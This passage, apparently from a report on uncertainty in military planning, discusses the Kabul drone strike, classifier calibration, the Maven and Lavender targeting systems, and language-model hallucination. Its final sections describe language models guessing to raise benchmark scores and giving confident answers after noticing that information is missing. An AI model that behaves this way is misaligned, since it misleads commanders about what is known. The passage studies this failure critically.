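Friedman randomly chose 689 officials to read a short explanation before the survey. They read that earlier participants had been overconfident and that nearly everyone would have done better by being less certain, and they saw a graph of the errors. This took them two minutes on average. Their Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who did not read the explanation (lower is better), and almost all of the improvement came from greater caution.

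This is a good result for two minutes of training, but the trained group still scored worse than someone who always answered "50 percent" would have. The officials took the survey straight after reading the warning, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts. Longer courses have also worked. Friedman cites six videos that improved intelligence analysts' accuracy and a one-hour online course that improved the public's forecasts of world events. A warning against overconfidence could make analysts who are already too cautious less accurate, so a trainer should score people's judgements before telling them which way to adjust.

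### The Kabul drone strike of August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State (ISIS-K) bombed the airport, killing 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians. Three days later, American forces fired a missile from a drone at a white Toyota Corolla parked in a courtyard three kilometres from the airport. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Ahmadi, was an aid worker.

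General Kenneth McKenzie, who headed U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM), explained the decision at a briefing, published as CENTCOM's *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, American leaders in Kabul received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats. Several mentioned a white Corolla. Up to six drones were watching a compound that analysts had linked to ISIS-K when a white Corolla arrived there at 8:52 in the morning. The strike team followed it for eight hours and took one event after another as confirmation:

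| What the team saw | How the team interpreted it | What the military later concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Men unloading bags and jugs at another compound, at about the time of a report that an ISIS-K leader was dropping off supplies | Activity that matched the report | The compound contained an aid organisation's office |
| Men loading packages into the car | Explosives | Probably water canisters |
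| A man walking up to the parked car | A fellow plotter | Nobody in or around the car was a threat |
| A large fireball after the missile hit | Explosives in the car | Most likely a propane tank behind the car |

Analysts judged one package to be explosives because of its size and how carefully Ahmadi handled it, according to military documents quoted in Fox News' *Afghan family continue to mourn lives lost in botched US drone strike*. People also handle heavy containers of water carefully. A sign supports a suspicion only if it is more likely with an attack than without one. Suppose the chance that this was the car in the warnings started at 5 percent. Four independent signs, each twice as likely from an attacker as from an ordinary driver, would raise it to about 46 percent. If an aid worker's errands would produce the same signs just as often, the chance would stay at 5 percent.

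The team had some evidence against its interpretation. McKenzie said that part of the intelligence conflicted with what the drones showed. The car also stopped twice at the aid office, but the team did not know what the building was. Video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general who led the official review, told reporters that the child's presence was "100 per cent not obvious; you have to be looking for it" (NZ Herald). Trees and an overhanging roof blocked part of the view, according to a military inquiry quoted by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties.

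Said's team interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had taken part in the strike. The Department of Defense's public summary, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), found no violation of law. It blamed execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for an existing belief. Said recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias, better information sharing during an operation and a review of how teams check for civilians.

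Officials disagreed about where the reasoning first went wrong. In September, McKenzie maintained that the first compound was an ISIS-K site, and pointed out that militants fired rockets from there the next day. In November, according to Janes, Said saw no reason to question the original intelligence but thought the error was probably in linking it to "a specific house" and "that car". If Said is right, the team spent the day gathering details about a car it had no good reason to follow.

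McKenzie and Said also described the time pressure differently. McKenzie stressed that it was "not a rushed strike", though he conceded that the team could not study the driver's normal routine. Said thought there had been too little time to reach sound conclusions, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021). More of the same surveillance would have helped only if someone had used it to test an innocent explanation, for example by finding out who worked at the second compound.

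The belief that the car held explosives persisted after the strike. That day, a CENTCOM spokesman cited "significant secondary explosions" as a sign of it and said there were no indications of civilian casualties. Yet six of nine witnesses said they had learned almost immediately that civilians might have died, according to documents described in the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*.

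Said repeatedly called the strike unique and warned against drawing conclusions about other drone operations. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* criticises the review as too narrow for this reason. Airwars describes a case from Iraq that supports the criticism. In Ramadi in 2015, American forces killed a child whom they had first taken for "an unknown heavy object".

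### When something expected is missing

Experience can also help people notice when they are mistaken. One of Klein's fire officers led his crew into a burning house, found what looked like the source of the fire at the back and sprayed it with water, which had less effect than it should have. The house was growing very hot but was strangely quiet. The officer did not know what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues infer that he noticed that the heat, noise and effect of the water did not fit together as they normally do. Another officer waited about 30 seconds for the white smoke that appears when water reaches the source of a fire. When he saw none, he began to doubt that he had found the source.

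Both officers had clear expectations that events could disprove within seconds, whereas the strike team in Kabul believed something that almost any errand would fit. Fire officers also learn from quick feedback, since a fire they have misjudged keeps burning. A military commander may have to judge enemy reserves only a few times in a career, and each time the opponent may be trying to look normal. Long service under those conditions can produce confidence without much accuracy. The stories are also biased, because officers remember a hunch that saved a crew better than hunches that came to nothing.

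A staff can draw on a commander's experience and still check it by asking in advance what should be visible if the commander's current belief is true. Suppose the commander at the river expects fuel trucks to visit the northern woods tonight, and puts the chance of a drone seeing them at 70 percent if the reserve is there and 10 percent if it is not. If the drone sees no trucks, the probability that the reserve is in the north falls from 60 percent to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.36), or about 33 percent. The plan with the highest average value then changes from the movable reserve to a northern crossing.

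The 70 percent is itself a judgement from experience, and the commander may be overconfident about it. If the drone would see the trucks only 40 percent of the time, their absence lowers the probability only to 50 percent, and the movable reserve remains the best plan.

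## How detection and data-fusion systems represent or lose uncertainty

The staff at the river could learn something from the absence of fuel trucks in the northern woods only if they knew how often a drone would see trucks that were there. When software watches the footage, detection rates and similar figures can be lost before the results reach the commander. A classifier gives each object a score, a cut-off turns the score into a yes or a no, a fusion platform merges the result with other reports, and a display draws a symbol on a map. Each step makes the information easier to use but can also remove something the commander needs to judge it. The worked examples below are illustrative and do not describe any real system.

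### What a classifier's score means

A typical image classifier computes a raw number for every label its developers gave it, then converts these numbers into shares that add up to 100 percent. If *z* stands for a raw number, the share for label *k* is:

exp(*z* for label *k*) ÷ sum of exp(*z*) over all labels

Suppose an object in the northern woods gets scores of 4 for "tank", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "background". The exponentials of these scores are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the share for "tank" is 54.6 ÷ 58.3, or 94 percent.

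A score of 94 percent for "tank" is a sound likelihood only if about 94 of every 100 objects with such scores turn out to be tanks. Training rewards high scores for the correct label on the training pictures, which can push scores towards 100 percent even when the classifier is right less often on new pictures. The scores must also add up to 100 percent across the available labels, so if there is no label for combine harvesters, a harvester's score has to go to tank, truck or background.

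Developers check scores by grouping them into bands and comparing each band with the results. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each band:

Calibration error = Σ (cases in band ÷ all cases) × |accuracy − average confidence|

For a detector tested on 1,000 objects, the calculation might look like this:

| Cases | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
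|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| 300 | 75% | 70% | 5 points |
| 200 | 55% | 55% | 0 points |

The calibration error is 0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 9 percentage points.

A low average calibration error can hide a large error in particular conditions. Suppose a detector gives 90 percent confidence to all of 1,000 detections, 950 of them in clear weather and 50 in snow. If it is right 88 percent of the time in clear weather and 30 percent in snow, its overall calibration error is only about 5 points, but its error in snow is 60 points. A commander planning a winter river crossing needs the calibration error for snow.

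### Overconfidence on unfamiliar input

The formula for the shares does not measure how much a new picture resembles the training pictures. An unfamiliar picture can therefore produce a high raw number for one label, and so a high score.

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental U.S. Air Force target-recognition program that was overconfident when given data from a different sensor. The first sensor looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, and the second looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program was right about 25 percent of the time on the new data but was 90 percent confident. The confidence worried him more than the errors did, and he blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

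A company building driverless cars can respond to such a failure by photographing more pedestrians from more angles, but an air force can't easily do the same with Russian or Chinese missiles. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* gives a civilian example of the same weakness, in which a model trained to find flooded buildings in Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape is different (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024). The paper adds that operators don't always notice when a system's performance drops.

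### From a score to an alarm

A detection system raises an alarm when an object's score passes a cut-off. An object that barely passed may then look the same as one that scored 99 percent to everyone who uses the system's output, and an object that fell just short may not appear at all.

The choice of cut-off matters most when the objects of interest are rare. Suppose a region contains 10,000 objects that could be missile launchers, but only 50 of them are. A detector finds 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 5 percent of everything else. It raises 45 correct alarms and about 498 false ones, so only about 8 percent of its alarms are right. The table compares this with a stricter cut-off that finds 60 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 0.2 percent of the rest:

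| | Lower cut-off | Higher cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers found | 45 | 30 |
| Launchers missed | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms | about 498 | about 20 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 8% | 60% |

The lower cut-off could be the better choice if analysts check every alarm, because they would examine 543 objects instead of 10,000 and miss only five launchers. The same cut-off would be disastrous for a force that fired at every alarm.

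If the scores are well calibrated, a staff can work out the cut-off from the harm each kind of error does. An alarm is worthwhile when the probability of a launcher is greater than

harm of a false alarm ÷ (harm of a false alarm + harm of a miss)

If a miss is 19 times as harmful as an unnecessary check, the system should raise an alarm when the probability that an object is a launcher reaches 1 ÷ 20, or 5 percent. If the alarm leads directly to a strike, a false alarm is much more harmful and the cut-off should be far higher. A cut-off that a manufacturer set for one use can therefore be wrong for another. Overconfident scores make any cut-off unreliable, because objects scored at 90 percent may be launchers much less often than that.

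The example also shows why a single accuracy figure is hard to interpret. With the lower cut-off, the detector classifies about 95 percent of the 10,000 objects correctly. A program that never raised an alarm would classify about 99.5 percent correctly but would find no launchers.

### Merging reports that share a source

Fusion software can combine reports by multiplying odds. The staff's initial probability of 0.60 that the reserve is in the north equals odds of 1.5 to 1. A report of "north" from a source that is right 80 percent of the time multiplies those odds by four (0.8 ÷ 0.2). The result is odds of 6 to 1, or a probability of 0.86, the same as calculated earlier for the drone.

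Suppose the same drone video enters the platform twice, once as a classifier's detection and once in an analyst's written summary. Software that treats these as independent multiplies the odds by four again. The odds become 24 to 1, a probability of 0.96, although there is no new evidence.

The commander would cross in the south at either probability, but would be much less willing to check first at the double-counted 0.96. A perfectly reliable report on the reserve would be worth about 11 points at 0.86 and only about 3 at 0.96. If each hour of delay subtracts 4 points, the commander should be ready to wait almost three hours for the report at 0.86, but only about 48 minutes at 0.96.

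To prevent this, a platform has to record which original observation each report came from and keep that record when someone rewrites or translates the report. If the origin is unknown, the software can average the two estimates instead of multiplying the evidence, so two estimates of 0.86 stay at 0.86. This avoids counting duplicates twice, but if the reports are independent, the estimate is too low and should be 0.96.

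A single source can dominate even without duplicate reports. Probasco and colleagues warn that some equipment may flood the data stream with reports from one sensor in one area, causing both people and computers to give that source too much weight. Other units may report little because their communications are poor, and some enemies are better than others at avoiding collection.

Fusion software must also determine which reports describe the same thing. If a camera records 30 tanks in the northern woods at noon and a radar detects 30 vehicles near the southern site at six, the enemy may have one reserve that moved or two separate forces. Software that draws only one explanation on the map hides the alternative. The software could keep both explanations and give each a probability, but the display would then have to show two possible maps.

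### What an empty map can mean

At the river, cloud over the southern bank might let a sensor find a reserve there only 30 percent of the time. Suppose that the sensor gives no false alarms and detects nothing. The probability that the reserve is in the south falls from 0.40 to

0.40 × 0.70 ÷ (0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60) = 0.28 ÷ 0.88 = 0.32

The map shows an empty area. It would also be empty if nobody had looked, or if a sensor that finds 95 percent of such reserves had searched in clear weather:

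| What happened in the south | Probability that the reserve is there | Average value of crossing there |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody looked | 0.40 | 68 |
| A sensor looked through cloud | 0.32 | 74.5 |
| A sensor looked in clear weather | 0.03 | 97.4 |

A commander who takes the empty area as proof that the southern bank is clear would value a crossing there at 100. If five independent searches, each with a 30 percent chance of finding the reserve if it is there, all found nothing, the probability that it is there would fall from 0.40 to about 0.10. But more flights may not help if they all pass over the same cloud, because it can hide the reserve from every one of them.

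A display could avoid the problem by shading each area according to when a sensor last searched it and how likely that sensor was to find a reserve. Ordinary unit symbols can't do this, because there is no unit to draw. NATO's standard symbols can show some doubt about units that do appear on the map, with a dashed outline for a suspected unit and places for the time of the report and its source grade. Operators can often hide these details to keep a crowded map readable, so the commander may not see them even when the system has them.

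The wording of an alert matters too. Probasco and colleagues compare "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with a statement that unrest followed in 90 percent of past cases with the same indicators. The second version shows where the number came from, so a commander can ask how many past cases there were and whether they resemble this one.

### Old records that still look current

The date of a record can disappear in the same way. Suppose 3 percent of the sites in a target database change use each year, and nobody updates the records. About 14 percent of the records would be wrong after five years, and about a quarter after ten (1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26). A barracks that has become a clinic keeps its old symbol, and a sharp new satellite image of the building may not show the change.

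Outdated records can cause errors even when a classifier makes no mistakes. A vision model may correctly find a building, and fusion software may correctly match it to a database entry, but the entry may describe what the building was ten years ago. Reports on the American strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 point to outdated records.

### Technical remedies and their limits

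Recalibration adjusts a classifier's scores to match its results on test pictures with known answers. A common method divides the classifier's raw numbers by a single constant, which developers choose to best fit the test pictures. In the tank example, dividing by 2 changes 4, 1 and 0 to 2, 0.5 and 0, which lowers the share for "tank" from 94 to 74 percent. The order of the labels stays the same, so the classifier makes as many mistakes as before but with less confidence. A constant chosen from the Air Force's oblique views might have been useless for the near-vertical ones, and finding a better one would have required labelled pictures from the new sensor.

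Developers can also train several models, each from a different starting point or on different pictures, and check whether they agree. If five models score an object as 95, 90, 40, 30 and 20 percent likely to be a tank, the average is 55 percent, and an analyst can see from the spread that the answer depends on the model used. Any one model alone might have given a confident answer. But models trained on similar pictures tend to make similar mistakes, so all five may mistake a good dummy for a real tank. Running five models also takes more computing power, which a small drone may not have.

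Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a list that should contain the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90 percent of the time. One version works as follows:

1. Set aside 99 labelled pictures that played no part in training.
2. For each picture, subtract the share the classifier gave to the correct label from 1. A high result means the classifier did badly.
3. Sort the results from lowest to highest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.85.
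4. For each new picture, list every label with a share of at least 0.15.

An object that scores 55 percent for "tank", 30 for "truck", 10 for "tractor" and 5 for "background" would get the answer "tank or truck". The method does not require calibrated classifier scores, but new pictures must come from the same conditions as the 99 pictures. An enemy can deliberately violate this requirement by changing camouflage.

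The 90 percent is also an average over all objects. In the region with 10,000 objects, a program could leave "launcher" off the list for all 50 launchers and still have the correct label on 99.5 percent of its lists. Developers can calculate a separate guarantee for launchers, but they need enough labelled pictures of launchers to do so.

A fourth approach tries to detect unfamiliar input before anyone relies on the score. The software uses the features the classifier extracts to measure how far a new picture is from the training pictures, and abstains if the distance is too great. That would be a sensible way to handle a new sensor angle, but it requires another cut-off, with its own misses and false alarms. If the check wrongly rejected 5 percent of 10,000 familiar pictures, someone would have to examine 500 of them by hand. A convincing dummy tank or a clinic in a former barracks would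 pass the check because it looks familiar.

Data-age labels are simpler. A platform can show when a sensor last observed something, fade old symbols, or draw a circle around a vehicle that grows with the distance it could have driven. Because the reserve at the river can drive between the sites in two hours, a sighting older than that no longer rules out either site. Buildings change more slowly, so they need a longer time scale. The label must give the date of the observation, not the date someone last saved the record, or copying an old file will make it look new.

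A label cannot correct an outdated record, so someone still has to check the record. The Decoder reports a proposal to compare target records automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send mismatches to a person. This could catch a former barracks that is now a clinic, but only if one of those services lists the clinic.

None of these methods can remove chance or say what an undecided enemy will do.

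### Maven's functions and published accuracy

The U.S. military's Maven is the best-documented system in this field, though much more has been published about its speed than about its errors. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone footage. The project's best-known product is now the Maven Smart System, a map-based platform built by Palantir.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the path from detection to strike. Vision models mark possible targets in live satellite or drone video with yellow boxes, and human analysts are responsible for checking the labels. A user can then select a target, compare the aircraft or weapons that could strike it by distance, time and fuel, and order the strike from the same screen. U.S. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. In exercises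 in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using the system matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff.

Maven spread quickly. According to CSIS, it had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS infers that it has since reached about 80,000, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. ArcaMax reports that every American regional command uses it. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that it has replaced as many as ten older systems for analysing data. During the 2026 war with Iran, the military used it in planning strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that use on classified networks rose 89 percent from one month to the next. The U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*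 describes an eight-hour course for operators and quotes an official saying that Maven is reaching units so fast that training must catch up.

Published accuracy figures for Project Maven are few and mostly old. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports about 80 percent accuracy in identifying people, vehicles and types of building a week into the first combat trials in 2017. The journalist Katrina Manson reports in her book *Project Maven* that the first models' accuracy fell below 30 percent in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 percent. According to The Kyiv Independent, Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, dropping to 30 percent in snow.

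These figures are consistent with a system that performs worse on unfamiliar input, but they are not comparable with one another. The reports do not say whether "accuracy" means the share of real objects that Maven found or the share of its labels that were right. None gives a false-alarm rate, so nobody outside the military can do the launcher calculation for Maven. CSIS says performance has improved dramatically since the 2023–2024 exercises but gives no error rate. It also says Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor", but its evidence covers how fast small teams worked, not how often they were wrong.

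Public evidence does not show how Maven handles uncertainty between the sensor and the map. Published descriptions omit whether a yellow box comes with a score, whether anyone has calibrated that score, and who sets the cut-off. They also don't explain how the platform recognises that two reports describe the same event, or whether users can tell which areas the sensors have searched. Classified manuals may contain these details. Probasco and colleagues did not have exact information about how the military systems they reviewed work, and DefenseScoop (2026) describes the organisations responsible for Maven as "mostly taciturn" about it.

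The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said his office is testing its algorithms diligently and that people and machines should check each other's mistakes. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered Maven to become a formal Pentagon programme. According to ArcaMax, his memo said this would enable rigorous testing and evaluation standards. The military was already using Maven in the war with Iran when he signed the memo. Published results broken down by weather, terrain and type of target would support Stanley's assurance better than more figures on speed.

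### Lavender

The main public account of Israel's Lavender system is a 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine, which relied on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants, and that the army changed the cut-off over time. By their account, the system had marked about 37,000 people at its peak. The Israeli military disputed this description, saying that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and denied using AI to identify terrorists.

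The officers also said that a check of several hundred cases had found Lavender right about 90 percent of the time. If that rate applied to all 37,000 people, about 3,700 would have been wrongly marked. The rate would hold only for the cut-off used in the check. Lowering the cut-off adds people with weaker evidence against them, so a larger share of those added would probably be wrongly marked. The check also relied on analysts' judgement of who counted as a militant, which could be mistaken.

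The human review that follows a score also seems to have changed. Probasco and colleagues cite reports that Lavender and a related system, Gospel, had extensive oversight before October 2023. Afterwards, one source said, "We didn't go through them one by one". If so, a score that had been a reason to investigate someone became close to a decision, without any change to the software.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, found it hard to establish which technologies such systems contain or, without privileged access, what role a system played in a particular use of force. No one has published a calibration study of Lavender, and the ratings behind individual strikes remain secret.

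### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

Researchers who cannot examine a system can still look for changes in what happened after its introduction. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, did this for Somalia in an analysis that Airwars published with The Intercept in November 2026. Citing Manson, he dates Maven's arrival at Baledogle airbase, where American special forces were stationed, to December 2017. He then compares Airwars' records for the two years before and after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts, from which the rate of deaths per strike follows:

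| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from more frequent strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The added strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher death rate per strike accounts for the other 19. Maven could have contributed to the increase in strikes, since one of its aims was to find more targets faster. But American strikes were increasing for other reasons too. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* reports that the yearly number of strikes roughly tripled after Donald Trump took office in January 2017, almost a year before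 Maven arrived.

The higher rate per strike could be due to chance. One in 7 of 64 strikes is about 9 harmful strikes, and one in 5 of 153 is about 31. If the true share of harmful strikes had stayed the same, a difference at least that large would appear roughly one time in four. This estimate is approximate because the published shares are rounded and the calculation assumes that strikes are independent.

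Changed rules could also explain it. According to The Intercept (2019), Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities in March 2017, which lifted the requirement for near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The looser rules covered about nine of the 24 months before Maven's arrival and all 24 months after it. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could have increased the number of strikes and the harm from each one, even without Maven.

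The choice of period also matters. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* reports an earlier comparison by Airwars, which counted at least 134 alleged civilian deaths in 276 American actions during Trump's first term and at least 59 in 67 actions under the two previous presidents. The rate therefore fell from 0.88 alleged deaths per action to 0.49 under Trump. This longer comparison includes ground operations and years with few strikes, and is no better a test of Maven, but a real effect of the software should not depend on which starting year the analyst chooses.

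The death counts are uncertain too. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths from reports that Airwars rated fair or that American forces confirmed. American forces accept five. Shabibi's two periods total at least 104 deaths in four years, more than Airwars' minimum of 91 for the whole campaign, so his count probably includes weaker reports. Hiiraan Online criticises Airwars for sometimes attributing strikes to the United States based on general references to international partners.

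Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that secrecy makes AI's role almost impossible to establish. His narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate, is sound. The Somalia figures do not show that Maven increased the harm either, although the headline "Introduction of AI to U.S. targeting saw increased civilian harm" suggests it did. Nor do they support Palantir's claim to Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians.

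Shabibi also describes one strike in which Maven's role is clearer. During the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men. A third, a farm worker named Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said his friends were driving him home from work. The U.S. military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

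If Barakat's account is right, the detector correctly identified a vehicle on the road. That label did not establish who was inside, and the public record does not show whether Maven gave the commander any indication that the occupants were unidentified. To measure Maven's effect on civilian harm, researchers would need the Pentagon to release a list of the strikes that used it, so they could compare those strikes with others made under the same rules in the same months.

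## How language models handle missing information in analysis and planning

A vision model at the river can only label what appears in its footage, but a language model can turn the photograph, the tracks, the prisoner's statement and the intercepted message into a full assessment, including sentences on points that none of them covers. Militaries already use such models. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) cites reports that Maven uses Anthropic's model Claude to help analyse intelligence and prioritise potential targets.

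### How a prompt becomes a plan

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. It uses all the text so far to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. Image classifiers apply the same formula to their labels. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. Many recent models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, but they produce those steps in the same way.

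*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) includes the full prompt for its experimental planner. The prompt instructs the model to act as a commander's assistant and supplies the mission, the terrain, the forces, short excerpts of doctrine and a template to fill in. For each plan, the model must write a name, an overview and a command for every friendly unit.

A language model can generate a sentence without evidence for it. It can write "The reserve is in the northern woods" as easily from one old photograph as from 30 nights of tracking. If a template has a heading for the enemy reserve, the model is likely to fill in a position whether or not anyone has found the reserve. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model trained to continue text does not, by default, decline to continue. Developers have to add that behaviour with further training,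 or users have to ask for it.

### Where a staff could look for doubt

A language model's word probabilities measure how likely a piece of text is rather than how likely it is to be true. Suppose that after "The reserve is in the", a model gives 50 percent to "north", 40 percent to "northern" and 10 percent to "south". "North" and "northern" mean the same thing here, so an analyst would have to add their probabilities to get 90 percent for the north. That figure would still need checking against past results, like any classifier's score.

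A model's stated confidence is easier to read because the model writes it out, for example as "90 percent". But the model generates that figure the same way it generates the rest of its text. According to *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, training teaches a model how people phrase their confidence, but not how accurate those people are.

A staff can also ask a language model where the enemy reserve is 20 times and compare the answers. If the answers differ, the assessment depends partly on chance in the model's choice of words, which a single answer would not show. All 20 answers can also agree and be wrong, because every run uses the same prompt, and one report in it that mistakes dummy tanks for real ones could affect them all. The share of runs that answer "north" is therefore not the probability that the reserve is there.

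Language models differ widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated 90 to 100 percent confidence in almost all its answers. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98 percent, but only about 82 percent of them were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

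In the river example, an error of that size would affect whether the commander checks the reserve's location more than which site the commander chooses. A commander who accepts a 98 percent chance that the reserve is in the north would value a perfect report at 1.6 points. At 82 percent, the report would be worth 14.4 points. If each hour of delay subtracts 4 points, the commander could justify waiting up to 24 minutes for the report in the first case and more than three and a half hours in the second.

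Larger models tend to be better calibrated than smaller ones, but newer models are not always better than older ones. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.103 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 0.367 for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which did worse than Google's previous generation. On a proof task in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 both had average calibration errors of 12 percentage points, but their errors reached 50 and 75 points, respectively, in their worst confidence bands. These companies have since released newer models, so a staff would need figures for the version it uses, on questions like its own.

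### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to a student facing a hard exam question. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, the student should always guess. Most tests of language models use this marking, and developers tune their models to do well on them.

Deducting points for wrong answers reduces the incentive to guess. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *c* points, and *p* is the chance of being right, a guess earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *c* ÷ (1 + *c*). With a penalty of 3 points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75 percent. Kalai and colleagues want to change how the leading tests are scored, because adding another test for invented facts would do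 little while those tests still reward guessing.

*DeclineCraft* (2026) shows how much a model can gain by guessing. Some of its questions rest on web pages published after the knowledge cut-off of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, so the model could not have learned the answers from them. Without access to documents, it still attempted most of these questions and scored 19.8 percent, while a model that correctly declined to answer all of them would have scored zero.

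Human raters add to the problem because developers reward models during training for answers that people prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models invent more about concepts that seldom appear in their training data, and that they respond in much the same way to concepts that do not exist. A small enemy unit or an obscure village could easily be that rare in the training data.

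### Tests of whether models decline

AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues introduced in 2025, mixes answerable questions with unanswerable ones, so a model cannot score well by declining everything. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) lists its six kinds of unanswerable question. Each has a counterpart at the river:

| Why the question has no good answer | Example at the river |
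|---|---|
| It leaves out a necessary fact | "Is the southern bank clear?", when nobody has looked |
| Nobody knows the answer | "What will the enemy commander do tomorrow?" |
| It contains a false premise | "Why did the reserve withdraw?", when it has not |
| It is subjective | "How many losses are acceptable?" |
| It has several readings | "Can we use the road?", without saying which vehicles |
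| The answer has changed since training | "Who commands the reserve?", after a new appointment |

Language models do poorly when a necessary fact is missing. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), leading models answered solvable questions well but abstained on only 18.6 to 41.4 percent of those that lacked information. In some failures, the model identifies the gap during its reasoning but still gives a definite answer, so a commander who reads only the final paragraph would not see that information was missing.

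Training can narrow this gap, but the trained models in the same study still gave unsupported answers to many questions with missing information. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a related remedy in its title. Shorter reasoning plausibly helps because a model that stops when it finds information missing has less opportunity to invent it.

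The way a test lets models express doubt may also affect how cautious they are. *ConfidenceBench* lets a model express "I don't know" as a confidence of 25 percent. On unknowable questions, the strongest models were too cautious, choosing that figure even though their guesses were right far more often than that. The models in the other study were not cautious enough, but the two tests used different questions, so the comparison does not prove that the format caused the difference. Still, a staff loses little by giving the model an explicit way to decline.

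A model that declines to answer a question may abstain, or it may deny the question's premise, which can be misleading. In *DeclineCraft*, denials made up 32.4 percent of responses to unanswerable questions when the models had no documents, and 13.8 percent when software retrieved documents for them once. If the enemy formed a new brigade last month, a model relying on its training data might tell the staff that no such brigade exists, when it would be much safer to say that it doesn't know.

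A correct refusal gives a staff only part of what it needs, because the commander still has to cross the river. AbstentionBench sorts its questions into answerable and unanswerable, but a planner has to recommend a plan even while treating the reserve's position as unknown. Asking for the missing fact is closer to staff work than refusing is. *EARS* (2026) describes a training method called Abstain-R1 that rewards a model for declining and then asking for clarification. It also cautions that tests made by altering answerable questions may not resemble the incomplete requests that real users write.

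### COA-GPT's river crossing without a gap

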